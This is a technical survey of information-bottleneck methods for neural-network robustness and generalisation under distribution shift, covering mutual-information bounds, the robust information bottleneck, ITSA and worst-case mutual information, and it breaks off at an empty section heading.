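# Information-bottleneck methods for robustness and generalisation under distribution shift in neural networks

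## Compression, prediction and shifted data: the background

An information bottleneck is a way of training a model to keep the information in its input that helps predict a label and discard the rest. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed it in *The information bottleneck method* (1999) as a general technique for summarising signals. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to neural networks, partly because they hoped that a network that kept less irrelevant detail would perform better when the data changed.

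The usual illustration of failure under distribution shift is a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the classifier can score well in training by recognising the landscape instead of the animal, and then miss a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment. Some later papers, including *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021), describe the classifier as a network that someone actually trained, and credit it to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). The opening figure of that paper instead gives a commercial image tagger's labels for three photographs of cows. The tagger returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence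 for an alpine pasture, no animal among its top five labels for one beach scene, and only "mammal" for another.

Beery and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of test pictures from camera locations it had trained on and 41.04% from new locations, although the species were much the same. When they cropped each picture to the animal, removing most of the background, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the background is probably only part of the problem.

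Green pasture is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label changes in other data. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation* means predicting accurately on data from a distribution that differs from the training distribution. A classifier that identifies cows by the pasture behind them cannot do this when cows appear against other backgrounds.

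### Measuring information

A toy example illustrates most of the definitions the theory needs. Let Y be the animal, which is a cow or a camel with equal probability, and let X be the background, a single bit that is either green or brown. In training, the background matches the animal 90% of the time.

The *entropy* of a variable Y, written H(Y), is the average uncertainty about Y before anyone observes it. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, an even split between cow and camel has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693, while a 90/10 split has an entropy of about 0.325.

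*Mutual information*, I(X;Y), is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Uncertainty about the animal is 0.693 nats before we see the background and 0.325 nats afterwards, so I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 0.368 nats.

The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q, as the average of ln(p/q) under p. It is 0.368 nats from a 90/10 distribution to a 50/50 one and 0.511 nats in the opposite direction, so the order matters. It is infinite if q assigns zero probability to an outcome that is possible under p. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of two variables to the distribution they would have if they were independent.

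A network's *encoder* turns the input X into an internal *representation* Z, from which a classifier predicts Y. The encoder receives the picture but not the label, so Z depends on Y only through X. This is written as a *Markov chain*, Y → X → Z. For example, Z might copy the background bit but flip it at random 10% of the time, regardless of the animal.

The *data-processing inequality* then gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing the input cannot add information about the label. In the example, Z matches the animal 82% of the time and carries 0.222 nats of information about it, down from 0.368 nats in X. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) gives a random flip as the optimal form of encoder for symmetric binary variables like these. The inequality also applies from layer to layer in a deep network, so later layers cannot recover information about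 the label that an early layer deletes.

### The objective

Tishby and colleagues started from data compression, where an engineer has to decide in advance which kinds of distortion matter. In their speech example, a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave but loses nothing for someone who wants only the words. They proposed letting a second variable, here the label Y, determine what is relevant. The encoder maps the input X to a representation Z and should make I(X;Z) small while keeping I(Z;Y) large, with a number β setting the trade-off.

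Papers disagree about which term β multiplies. The original objective attaches it to prediction, minimising I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), so that a larger β means *less* compression. Zaidi and colleagues attach it to compression. Every formula from here on follows the second convention:

minimise −I(Z;Y) + βI(X;Z)

A larger β therefore means more compression, and a value from the 1999 paper converts to this one as its reciprocal.

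At β = 0 the objective does not reward compression, so Z can simply copy X. With a very small positive β, the best encoder still keeps all the information about the label, but as little other information about X as possible. At the opposite extreme, the encoder maps every input to the same point. This is certain once β reaches 1, because the data-processing inequality gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), so the penalty for keeping information is at least as large as the gain. The interesting values lie between 0 and 1, and the best encoder for a given value rarely has an explicit formula.

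The collapsed encoder shows why stability alone is a poor goal. It predicts the same thing for every picture, however the scenery changes, but in the toy example it is right half the time.

Two separate claims about compression go by the same name. The first is that adding a compression term to the training loss improves a network, and the second is that ordinary training compresses without such a term. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, argued that networks must compress their input in order to generalise, though they saw "no reason to believe" that existing training methods reached the optimum. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, then reported that small networks first fit the labels and then spend most of training losing information about the input. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues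 (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, disputed this. They reproduced the effect with the tanh activation function, which flattens out at both ends, but not with ReLU, which is more common in practice. They also found that some networks generalised without compressing, while others compressed but did not generalise. Moreover, in a network with continuous activations and no internal noise, I(X;Z) is generally infinite, so the measured value depends on how the analyst bins the activations. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) later found some compression with non-flattening functions too, so the dispute over the second claim is not fully settled. Robustness under shift depends on the first claim, which remains open either way, because a network that does not compress spontaneously might still benefit from a penalty that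 makes it do so.

### Kinds of shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and in use. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, measure it with the tools above. Let T record whether an example comes from the training data or the test data. Then

I(X,Y;T) = I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X)

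The first term on the right is *covariate shift*, a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x). The second is *concept shift*, a change in the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x). For example, covariate shift occurs when images show the same animals against new backgrounds, while concept shift would occur if a hospital changed its criteria for a diagnosis and the same scan received a different label.

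The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift is less clear when test inputs fall outside the training *support*, the set of values to which the training distribution gives positive probability or density. The training distribution does not define p(y|x) at these inputs. Real images from a new camera are quite likely to fall outside the training support. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails when the training and test supports do not match, and proposes a replacement.

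Some methods for OOD generalisation use extra information about where the data came from. An *environment*, or domain, is one source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera location. *Empirical risk minimisation (ERM)* is ordinary training, which pools all the environments and minimises the average loss. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small regression problem in which ERM generalises poorly. A variable X₁ causes Y with noise of variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and Y causes X₂ with noise of variance 1. Least squares on both variables puts a weight of 10/11 on X₂ in the first environment and 20/21 in the second, because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y. If someone later sets X₂ to a million, the prediction will be far from Y. Regression on X₁ alone is much less accurate in training, but its coefficient is 1 in both environments and remains 1 when X₂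 is changed.

*Invariant risk minimisation (IRM)*, which the same paper introduced, tries to find the second kind of predictor. It looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment, and in practice approximates this condition with a penalty on gradients. Suppose green backgrounds accompany 80% of cows in one country and 90% in another, and brown backgrounds accompany the same shares of camels. A classifier that uses only the background should be 80% confident in the first country and 90% in the second, so no single set of probabilities is best in both, and IRM rejects the background. This relies on a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. If the loss counted only mistakes, "green means cow" would be the best background rule in both countries and would satisfy IRM's condition. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that the method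 depends on the spurious correlation varying between training environments while the useful one stays fixed. If the share were 85% in both countries, IRM would have no basis for rejecting the background.

### What compression throws away

The basic information bottleneck uses no environment labels, but Federici and colleagues partly explain why it could still help under distribution shift. If the relation between the full input and the label differs between training and test, a model that reproduces the training relation perfectly must make errors on the test data. An encoder that keeps all the information in the input leads to such a model. To avoid these errors under concept shift, the encoder must therefore discard some information, including some that was useful in training.

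Discarding can also help when the shift is purely covariate. Extend the toy example so that the picture has two bits, the animal's shape and the background, and let the shape determine the label exactly. The background matches the shape 90% of the time in training and 50% in the test data, and there are equally many examples of each. The total distribution shift comes to 0.102 nats, and all of it is covariate, since a cow shape means a cow in both. What the classifier has to cope with depends on the encoder:

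- If Z keeps both bits, the classifier faces the same 0.102 nats of covariate shift.
- If Z keeps only the shape, there is no shift left at all.
- If Z keeps only the background, the covariate shift disappears and 0.102 nats of *concept* shift take its place.

With the background-only encoder, green and brown are as common after the shift as before, so monitoring the distribution of Z would not reveal that accuracy had fallen from 90% to 50%.

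Compression selects the right encoder in this example, which is essentially one that Ahuja and colleagues use to motivate the bottleneck. An encoder that keeps both bits retains 1.018 nats and one that keeps only the shape retains 0.693, yet both determine the label completely. Keeping only the background also retains 0.693 nats but predicts the label less well. Keeping only the shape is therefore the best choice for any β strictly between 0 and 1. ERM does not distinguish the shape-only classifier from the many others that put some weight on the background and also make zero training errors. Those classifiers can go wrong if the background variable later takes values outside the training range.

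The same paper has a second example that goes the other way. Two stable bits, X₁ and X₂, determine the label through their exclusive-or (whether they differ), but noise flips the result some of the time. A spurious bit is a copy of the finished label with noise of its own, and in training that noise is smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that the label departs from the stable rule 25% of the time and the spurious bit departs from the label 10% of the time. In nats:

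| What Z keeps | Cost, I(X;Z) | Information about the label, I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stable bits | 1.386 | 0.131 |
| Only their exclusive-or | 0.693 | 0.131 |
| Only the spurious bit | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Exclusive-or and spurious bit | 1.304 | 0.417 |

Ahuja and colleagues attribute the failure to entropy, arguing that compression rules out the two stable bits because together they have more entropy than the spurious bit. That is true of an encoder that stores the stable bits separately. An encoder that stores only their exclusive-or retains exactly as much information as one that stores the spurious bit, but it still scores worse because the spurious bit predicts better in training. Among the encoders in the table, the best one for β below about 0.08 keeps both kinds of feature. Between about 0.08 and 0.53 the best encoder keeps only the spurious feature, and from about 0.53 upwards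 it keeps nothing. Over most of the useful range, stronger compression therefore makes the representation more dependent on the feature that will fail under shift.

The two examples differ in whether the stable features predict the label at least as well as the shortcut does. Mutual information does not distinguish a stable bit from a spurious one. The objective penalises a nat of information about the background as much as a nat about the animal's shape, and all its quantities come from the training distribution alone. Federici and colleagues write that the criterion "blindly discards data-features", and that removing the wrong ones can increase the concept shift that the classifier faces. In the second example, IRM would reject the spurious bit, provided its noise level varied between environments.

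## How compression limits changes in a model's output distribution

A model's outputs can be stable in two senses. They are stable *in distribution* if the mix of outputs over a whole dataset stays the same when the data change. For example, a wildlife classifier might label about 30% of pictures as deer both before and after the cameras move. Outputs are stable *for each input* if a small change to a picture does not change the model's output for it.

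The distribution of a model's outputs can be stable when its outputs for individual pictures are not, and vice versa. Suppose an encoder copies the background bit of the toy example, and someone recolours every picture so that green becomes brown and brown becomes green. Half the pictures are green both before and after the swap, so the distribution of Z stays the same even though Z flips for every picture. Conversely, a classifier whose output is unaffected by any small change to a picture will still label more pictures as cows when more of them show cows, as it should.

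Outputs can be stable in either sense and still be wrong. Under concept shift, such as when a hospital adopts new diagnostic criteria, a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same scans, but some of those outputs are now mistakes. A change of a few pixels can also change the correct label, for example when those pixels show a small tumour. The bounds from compression limit how much the outputs change, but they do not involve the new labels, so they cannot establish whether the outputs should have changed.

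### Bounds for shifted inputs

Let training inputs have distribution p_X and shifted inputs q_X, and pass both through the same encoder p(z|x). The representations then have distributions p_Z and q_Z, and KL(q_Z‖p_Z) measures the change in the output distribution. The chain rule splits the divergence between the joint distributions of X and Z in two ways:

KL(q_XZ‖p_XZ) = KL(q_X‖p_X) + 0

KL(q_XZ‖p_XZ) = KL(q_Z‖p_Z) + E_q[KL(q(x|z)‖p(x|z))]

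The zero in the first line is the encoder's contribution, since the encoder is the same before and after the shift. The last term of the second line cannot be negative. Therefore

KL(q_Z‖p_Z) ≤ KL(q_X‖p_X)

This is the data-processing inequality for divergences. It holds for every encoder, including one that copies its input, so it owes nothing to compression.

A noisy encoder usually makes the shift in its output distribution smaller than the shift in its input distribution. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (Makur and Zheng, 2015) defines the *contraction coefficient* η as the largest possible ratio of output divergence to input divergence for a given encoder and training distribution. This gives KL(q_Z‖p_Z) ≤ η·KL(q_X‖p_X), where η is between 0 and 1, p is the training distribution, q is the shifted distribution, X is the input and Z is the encoder's output.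 For an encoder that flips the background bit 10% of the time, η is (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64, so the KL divergence from a shift in the background is at most 64% as large after encoding.

The same coefficient limits how much information about the label the encoder can keep, because I(Z;Y) ≤ η·I(X;Y). In the toy example, Z keeps 0.222 of the 0.368 nats, or 60%, which is just under the limit. An encoder with a small η damps every shift, but it also loses most of the information about every possible label.

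For an encoder that adds Gaussian noise of variance s to its input, Klartag and Ordentlich (2024), in *The strong data processing inequality under the heat flow*, prove that

η ≤ 1/(1 + s/C_LS)

Here C_LS is the *log-Sobolev constant* of the training distribution. It is 1 for a standard Gaussian and larger for other distributions with the same variance. It can be infinite, in which case the bound is 1 and does not guarantee any contraction. Finite variance alone does not ensure contraction. For example, if X has exponential tails and the shifted data consist only of inputs beyond a distant threshold L, the input divergence is about L nats. The output divergence is also close to L because noise of a fixed size has little effect on a shift that large.

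Mutual information enters by another route. The distribution q_Z is an average of the encoder's distributions p(z|x) over the shifted inputs, and KL divergence is convex, so

KL(q_Z‖p_Z) ≤ E_q[KL(p(z|x)‖p_Z)]

If we averaged the right-hand side over the training inputs instead, it would equal I(X;Z). Suppose the shifted distribution never gives an input more than C times the density it had in training, so that q/p ≤ C everywhere. Then

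KL(q_Z‖p_Z) ≤ C·I(X;Z)

Compression stabilises outputs most directly by limiting how much the output distribution can change. For a given C, halving I(X;Z) halves that limit.

The bound doesn't apply if q gives positive probability to inputs outside the training support, because no finite C exists in that case. I(X;Z) is computed over the training inputs alone, so the encoder's behaviour elsewhere doesn't affect it. For example, an encoder could output standard Gaussian noise for every training input and the same noise centred on 1,000 for every other input. It would have I(X;Z) = 0, the maximum compression, but moving all the inputs off the support would change the output distribution by 500,000 nats. A trained network is unlikely to behave this way, but the bottleneck objective doesn't rule it out. The data-processing bound also fails off the support, because the input divergence is infinite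 there. Some theorems on OOD generalisation assume overlapping supports for this reason.

### A Gaussian example

Let X have mean 0 and variance 1, and let Z = aX + N, where N is independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 and a² = 0.778. Zaidi and colleagues report that this form of encoder is optimal for jointly Gaussian data. It retains I(X;Z) = ½ ln(1 + a²), or about 0.288 nats. Dividing Z by a gives X plus noise of variance 1/0.778 = 1.285, so the contraction coefficient is 1/(1 + 1.285) = 0.438.

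Now change the variance of X and keep the encoder fixed. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same mean is ½(r − 1 − ln r), where r is the ratio of their variances. In nats:

| | Variance falls to 0.25 | Variance rises to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Input divergence, KL(q_X‖p_X) | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Bound from mutual information, C·I(X;Z) | 0.58 (C = 2) | infinite |
| Convexity bound, before introducing C | 0.12 | 0.94 |
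| Contraction bound, η × input divergence | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| True output divergence, KL(q_Z‖p_Z) | 0.035 | 0.24 |

When the variance falls, the density ratio q/p peaks at 2 in the centre of the distribution. The mutual-information bound is about 16 times the true value and weaker than the bound from the data-processing inequality alone, which does not account for compression. When the variance rises, the two densities have the same support, but their ratio grows without limit in the tails. The bound is therefore infinite, although the output distribution changes by only 0.24 nats.

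The mutual-information bound gets much looser as dimensions are added. With ten independent copies of this input, each falling to variance 0.25, C is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the bound is about 2,950 nats, while the true output divergence is 0.35 and the contraction bound is 1.4. Photographs have many thousands of coordinates, so C·I(X;Z) is probably more useful for explaining why compression might help than as a number to calculate for real models.

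The contraction bound is exact when only the mean of X changes. A shift of 10 in the mean produces an input divergence of 50 nats and an output divergence of 21.9 nats. Compression by noise reduces a shift proportionally but does not limit how large the output shift can be.

### Why a compressed encoder can still be sensitive

The bounds so far concern whole distributions. Stability for each input needs a measure of how fast p(z|x) changes with x, and Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, use the *Fisher information* of the encoder:

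Φ(Z|X) = E[‖∇ₓ ln p(Z|X)‖²]

For Z = aX + N, the average squared rate at which the log-density of Z changes with the input is a², or 0.778.

Φ can be high even when I(X;Z) is low. Dividing X by 10 while leaving Z unchanged keeps I(X;Z) at 0.288 nats, because mutual information does not depend on the scale of either variable. But the encoder now multiplies its input by 10a before adding noise, so Φ rises a hundredfold to 77.8. A step of 0.1 in the rescaled input changes the distribution of Z by 0.39 nats, compared with 0.004 nats for the same step in the original input.

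This is only a change of units, since 0.1 on the new scale is 1 on the old one. But a change is "small" only relative to a scale, and I(X;Z) does not include one. In practice, the application sets the scale. For example, if an attacker may alter each pixel by up to 10% of its range, an encoder can meet a strict limit on I(X;Z) and still keep exactly the details that the attacker can change.

Sensitivity can grow without limit while the information stays below one bit. For example, a representation that is either 0 or 1, with probabilities given by a logistic function of wX, can retain at most ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Pensia and colleagues show that its Fisher information at an input x is w² times the product of the two outcomes' probabilities. For a standard Gaussian input and a large w, this averages about 0.4w. Increasing w makes the switch from 0 to 1 steeper, so smaller changes in the input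 near the boundary can flip the output.

### The robust information bottleneck

Pensia and colleagues therefore penalise Φ directly. Their *robust information bottleneck* has two versions. With λ as the weight on Fisher information, the first is

minimise mmse(Y|Z) + λΦ(Z|X)

and the second is

minimise −I(Z;Y) + βI(X;Z) + λΦ(Z|X)

The term mmse(Y|Z) is the smallest mean squared error that any function of Z can achieve when predicting Y. It suits numerical labels, for which low conditional entropy of Y given Z does not guarantee a small error. The second version adds one term to the ordinary bottleneck objective.

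A Taylor expansion connects Φ to stability for each input. If an input x moves a small distance ε in the direction of a unit vector u, then

KL(p(z|x+εu)‖p(z|x)) ≈ (ε²/2)·uᵀF(x)u ≤ (ε²/2)·Φ(x)

where F(x) is the Fisher information matrix at x and Φ(x), the sum of its diagonal entries, is the sensitivity at that input. Pensia and colleagues state the result as an equality with Φ(x), but the last step of their proof is an inequality, and with more than one input dimension the right-hand side is generally only an upper bound. It can be a loose one. For a random direction the expected divergence is smaller by a factor equal to the number of dimensions, which is 784 for a 28-by-28 image.

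The same paper turns this into a guarantee about predicted labels. Suppose the model draws Z many times for an input and returns the most common label, and call the probability gap between the top label and the runner-up the *margin*. A step of length ε can shrink the margin by at most about ε√Φ(x), so any input with a larger margin keeps its label. Averaging over inputs, and assuming that the error in the Taylor expansion is uniformly small, the share of inputs that keep their label everywhere within distance ε is at least

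P(margin > m) − ε²Φ(Z|X)/m²

for any threshold m. For example, if 95% of inputs have a margin above 0.5, Φ is 1 and ε is 0.1, then at least 91% of inputs keep their label. This is the label that the model gave in the first place, whether or not it was right. A classifier built on Z cannot undo the protection either, because its prediction Ŷ satisfies Φ(Ŷ|X) ≤ Φ(Z|X).

Although low mutual information does not imply low sensitivity, the converse does hold under suitable conditions. For an input with d dimensions, Pensia and colleagues prove that

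I(X;Z) ≤ h(X) − (d/2) ln[2πe·d / (Φ(Z|X) + J(X))]

Here h(X) is the differential entropy of the inputs and J(X) is the average squared slope of their log-density. An upper limit on Φ therefore also limits I(X;Z), which is why the paper also considers the second objective with β = 0. In the Gaussian example, the bound is exact and equals 0.288 nats. However, the lemma needs a smooth input distribution. Klartag and Ordentlich point out that J can be infinite, for example for a uniform distribution on a convex set, in which case the bound gives no information.

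#### Linear encoders and Gaussian data

For a linear encoder Z = AX + N with unit noise, Φ is the sum of the squared entries of A, ‖A‖_F². The penalty is then ℓ₂ weight decay. It works by lowering the signal-to-noise ratio, so that small changes in the input are lost in the noise.

When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the best Z under either objective is a linear map of X plus Gaussian noise. The first objective has an explicit solution if the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It uses the eigenvectors of the matrix Σ_xyΣ_yx, which describes how strongly each direction in the input varies together with the label. A direction with eigenvalue s receives a signal-to-noise ratio of

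√(s/λ) − 1 if s is greater than λ, and 0 otherwise

For a single input with variance 1 whose covariance with the label is 1, a penalty of λ = 0.04 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 4. Dividing the input by 10 reduces its covariance with the label to 0.1 and s to 0.01, so the encoder drops the input. The ordinary bottleneck would retain the same information about the label in both cases. Pensia and colleagues consider this dependence on scale an advantage of their method, which seems right as long as the scale of the data reflects the changes the model will face.

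If the inputs again have equal variances and are uncorrelated, the second objective splits into a separate one-dimensional minimisation for each direction. With β = 0 and a small enough λ, the second objective has a closed-form solution for other covariances as well. Under both objectives, the encoder drops directions one after another as λ grows, much as the ordinary Gaussian bottleneck does as β grows.

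#### Training and tests

Other distributions need an approximation. The variational version of the method uses a network that outputs a mean μⱼ(x) and a standard deviation σⱼ(x) for each coordinate of Z. A second network predicts Y from Z, and its squared error is an upper bound on mmse(Y|Z). The Fisher term needs no such bound, because the density of Z given x is known. For this encoder it works out to

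Φ(x) = Σⱼ (‖∇μⱼ(x)‖² + 2‖∇σⱼ(x)‖²) / σⱼ(x)²

although Pensia and colleagues estimate it by drawing one random sample of Z per input. With constant noise it reduces to a penalty on the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The expense comes in training, which has to differentiate these gradients again with respect to the weights.

One synthetic test has two classes centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with variance 2 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second. The most accurate linear classifier relies almost entirely on the second coordinate and is right 99.0% of the time. But its boundary passes close to many points, so an adversary who can move each point a distance of 1.1 reduces its accuracy to 49.5%. A classifier that weights the coordinates equally scores 91.1% on clean data and 61.8% under the same attack. Increasing the Fisher penalty rotates the solution from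 the first classifier towards the second. If the penalty is too strong, the noise obscures the feature and accuracy falls to 50%.

Tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, showed a similar pattern. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel's value by a fixed amount, here 0.1, in the direction that raises the loss. Without the penalty, a one-layer network classified 14.31% of attacked digits correctly and a deeper network 2.6%. Raising λ improved accuracy on attacked digits and lowered it on clean ones, though in the deeper network a large enough λ lowered both. Pensia and colleagues also report that stronger attacks defeated their classifiers. The experiments support the claim that the penalty reduces sensitivity, but they use one easy dataset, and the penalty falls well short of a dependable defence.

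### Sensitivity penalties against shortcuts

Sensitivity to small changes and failure on a new source of data are different problems, so penalising the first may not reduce the second. In *ITSA*, Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does in stereo matching, where a network estimates depth from the horizontal offset, or disparity, between the left and right views of a scene. Developers often train such networks on computer-generated scenes because accurate depth labels for real scenes are expensive, and the networks then perform poorly on real images.

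Part of the cause appears to be that the networks rely on a shortcut, the close match in colour between the two views of each synthetic scene. When Chuah and colleagues converted only the left image to greyscale, the average disparity error of one network, PSMNet, rose from 1.38 to 37.68 pixels, although the geometry had not changed.

They first ran a small comparison on digits. All the networks trained on MNIST, where digits have plain black backgrounds, and were then scored on MNIST-M, which places the same digits on patches of colour photographs:

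| Training method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST-M accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.9% | 40.9% |
| Information bottleneck | 99.0% | 21.8% |
| Robust information bottleneck | 98.3% | 52.8% |
| ITSA | 98.1% | 56.9% |

The ordinary bottleneck had the best accuracy on familiar data but about half the accuracy of ERM on the new backgrounds. This result fits the theory, because coloured backgrounds lie outside the support of the MNIST training set, where I(X;Z) does not constrain the encoder. However, one toy experiment cannot show how bottlenecks behave in general.

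The robust bottleneck requires second derivatives, which take too much computation for stereo images, so ITSA approximates the bottleneck. For each image x, the method calculates the gradient of the features z with respect to the pixels, takes a step of length ε = 0.5 in that direction to get an altered image x*, and extracts new features z*. Training then minimises the usual disparity error plus a penalty proportional to ‖z − z*‖, the distance between the two sets of features.

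The connection with Fisher information is looser than the derivation suggests. Stereo networks usually have deterministic encoders, for which p(z|x) is concentrated at a single point and Φ is not defined. Chuah and colleagues therefore replace the divergence between distributions with the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Unlike Φ, ‖z − z*‖ can change under a smooth, invertible transformation of Z, so a network could reduce the penalty by shrinking its features and letting later layers scale them up again.

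ITSA nevertheless improved results considerably. When trained only on synthetic scenes, PSMNet misjudged the disparity by more than 3 pixels at 27.4% of the measured points in KITTI 2012, a set of real driving scenes. The full method reduced this error to 5.2%. Most of the gain came from training on the altered images, which reduced the error to 8.1% without the feature penalty. The altered images also accounted for most of the gain in a second network, GwcNet, whose error fell from 11.7% to 5.3% with them and to 4.9% when the penalty was added. The ablation therefore supports the choice of perturbation more strongly than it supports the Fisher-style loss.

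Chuah and colleagues also compared ITSA with fine-tuning on real KITTI images. The fine-tuned PSMNet had a lower error rate than the ITSA version in sunshine (3.94% against 4.78%) but a much higher one at night (16.66% against 8.56%). For CFNet, a stronger network designed for this kind of transfer, fine-tuning gave a lower average error than ITSA (4.36% against 4.98%). ITSA also improved semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. For a network trained on video-game scenes and tested on real streets, it raised the average overlap with the correct regions from 28.71% to 35.36%. Errors remained large in heavy rain and very low light.

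The method assumes that shortcuts are highly sensitive to changes in the input. This is plausible for fine colour statistics in stereo pairs, but less so for the cow in the pasture. Green grass fills most of the photograph, and small changes to the pixels do not turn it into sand, while the outline of a distant animal may depend on a few dozen pixels. A sensitivity penalty could therefore keep the grass and discard the animal, for the same reason that the Gaussian solution drops an input after someone divides it by 10.

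### Worst-case loss of information

Φ is an average over inputs. An encoder with Φ(x) = 100 at 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere has the same average as one with Φ(x) = 1 everywhere, but an adversary could exploit the first much more easily at its sensitive inputs. Φ also describes only very small changes, so it does not determine what happens after a step of realistic size.

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, propose a measure that addresses both limitations. For a deterministic encoder g, the *representation vulnerability* is

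RV_ε(g) = sup [I(X;g(X)) − I(X′;g(X′))]

where the supremum runs over every distribution of X′ within an ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the training inputs. In plain terms, an adversary may move each input by up to ε, and the vulnerability is the most information that the representation can lose as a result. The moved inputs may lie outside the training support. A limit on distance still makes sense there, whereas the density ratio C does not.

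Zhu and colleagues then prove a limit on how robust any classifier built on the representation can be. Define the *adversarial risk* as the probability that at least one point within ε of an input receives the wrong label, judged by the original input's label. If all K classes are equally common, then for every classifier h that uses Z = g(X),

adversarial risk of h ≥ 1 − [I(X;Z) − RV_ε(g) + ln 2] / ln K

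The difference I(X;Z) − RV_ε(g) is the information that remains under the worst attack. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an adversarially trained network had an estimated 1.08 nats left. The theorem then limits its accuracy under attack to (1.08 + ln 2)/ln 10, or 77.0%. With two equally common classes, the limit is always at least ln 2/ln 2, or 100%, so it rules nothing out.

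The theorem gives a necessary condition for robustness that limits how heavily a representation can be compressed. In a ten-class task, a representation that retains only 0.288 nats cannot support more than 42.6% accuracy, even with no vulnerability. Zhu and colleagues therefore *maximise* the information that remains under the worst attack, whereas the bottleneck minimises I(X;Z). They also found that the output layers of adversarially trained networks carried more information about ordinary inputs than those of standard networks, up to an estimated 1.75 nats compared with 1.25. A network that retains less information is evidently not always harder to attack.

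Neither term is easy to measure. Zhu and colleagues estimate mutual information with a second neural network and search for the worst perturbation by gradient steps, which may not find it. On CIFAR-10, the resulting upper bounds on accuracy were about 75% for adversarially trained networks, whose actual accuracy was around 50%, and about 30% for standard networks, whose actual accuracy was close to zero.

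They also trained an encoder on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images to maximise the surviving information, and compared it with one trained to maximise ordinary mutual information. With a small, normally trained classifier on top, accuracy under attack was 14.1% for the first encoder and 0.2% for the second. Adversarial training of the classifier raised these figures to 31.5% and 15.1%. Adversarial training of the whole network with labels reached 40.5%.

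## Why the objective rarely has a closed form

Zhu and colleagues had to estimate mutual information with a second neural network because they had no formula for it. The ordinary bottleneck usually has the same problem. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* names two cases in which exact methods work: discrete variables with few possible values, and jointly Gaussian variables. These cases are worth solving first because their solutions show which quantities are missing when the encoder is a neural network.

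### Discrete variables

If X, Y and Z each take only a few values, the encoder is a table of probabilities p(z|x) with one row per input. Tishby and colleagues set the derivative of the objective with respect to each entry to zero, subject to every row summing to 1. The best encoder must then satisfy three equations at once:

p(z|x) = [p(z)/N(x)] · exp(−KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))/β)

p(z) = Σₓ p(x)p(z|x)

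p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x)p(z|x)p(x)/p(z)

Here N(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities over z sum to 1 for each x. The first equation assigns each input mostly to values of z whose label distributions resemble its own. When β is small, compression is weak and dividing the KL divergence by β magnifies any mismatch, so the assignment becomes nearly deterministic.

These equations don't give the encoder explicitly, because p(y|z) in the first one depends on the encoder. They suggest an iterative algorithm that starts with a guessed encoder, calculates p(z) and p(y|z) from it, puts them into the first equation to get a new encoder, and repeats. In the toy example, with β = 0.3 and Z initially copying the background bit with an error rate of 30%, successive rounds lower the error rate to 14.6%, 3.1%, 0.56% and 0.32%, and it settles at about 0.31%.

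Tishby and colleagues prove that the iterations converge, but not that they reach the best encoder. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) describes the equations as a necessary condition for a local minimum, and *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) lists the algorithm's output as "a fixed point". If the initial error rate in the toy example is 50%, Z is independent of the background, so every z has the same p(y|z) and the algorithm never leaves the collapsed encoder. The collapsed encoder is optimal when β is 0.64 or more, but not when β is 0.3.

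A collapsed start is easy to avoid, but the algorithm can still get stuck at an encoder that isn't the best one. Suppose three species make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the pictures, the picture determines the species, and Z may take only two values. The best encoder separates the most common species from the other two and retains 0.693 nats. If the algorithm starts with the rarest species separated from the others, it stays there and retains only 0.500 nats, because moving any picture to the other group would put it where its own label has probability zero, making the KL divergence in the first equation infinite. Tishby and colleagues suggest starting from the collapsed encoder and following the solution gradually as β changes. This gives the algorithm a sensible starting point at each value of β, but doesn't guarantee that it will find the best encoder.

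The table needs a row for each possible input, so its size is a more basic limit. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

### Jointly Gaussian variables

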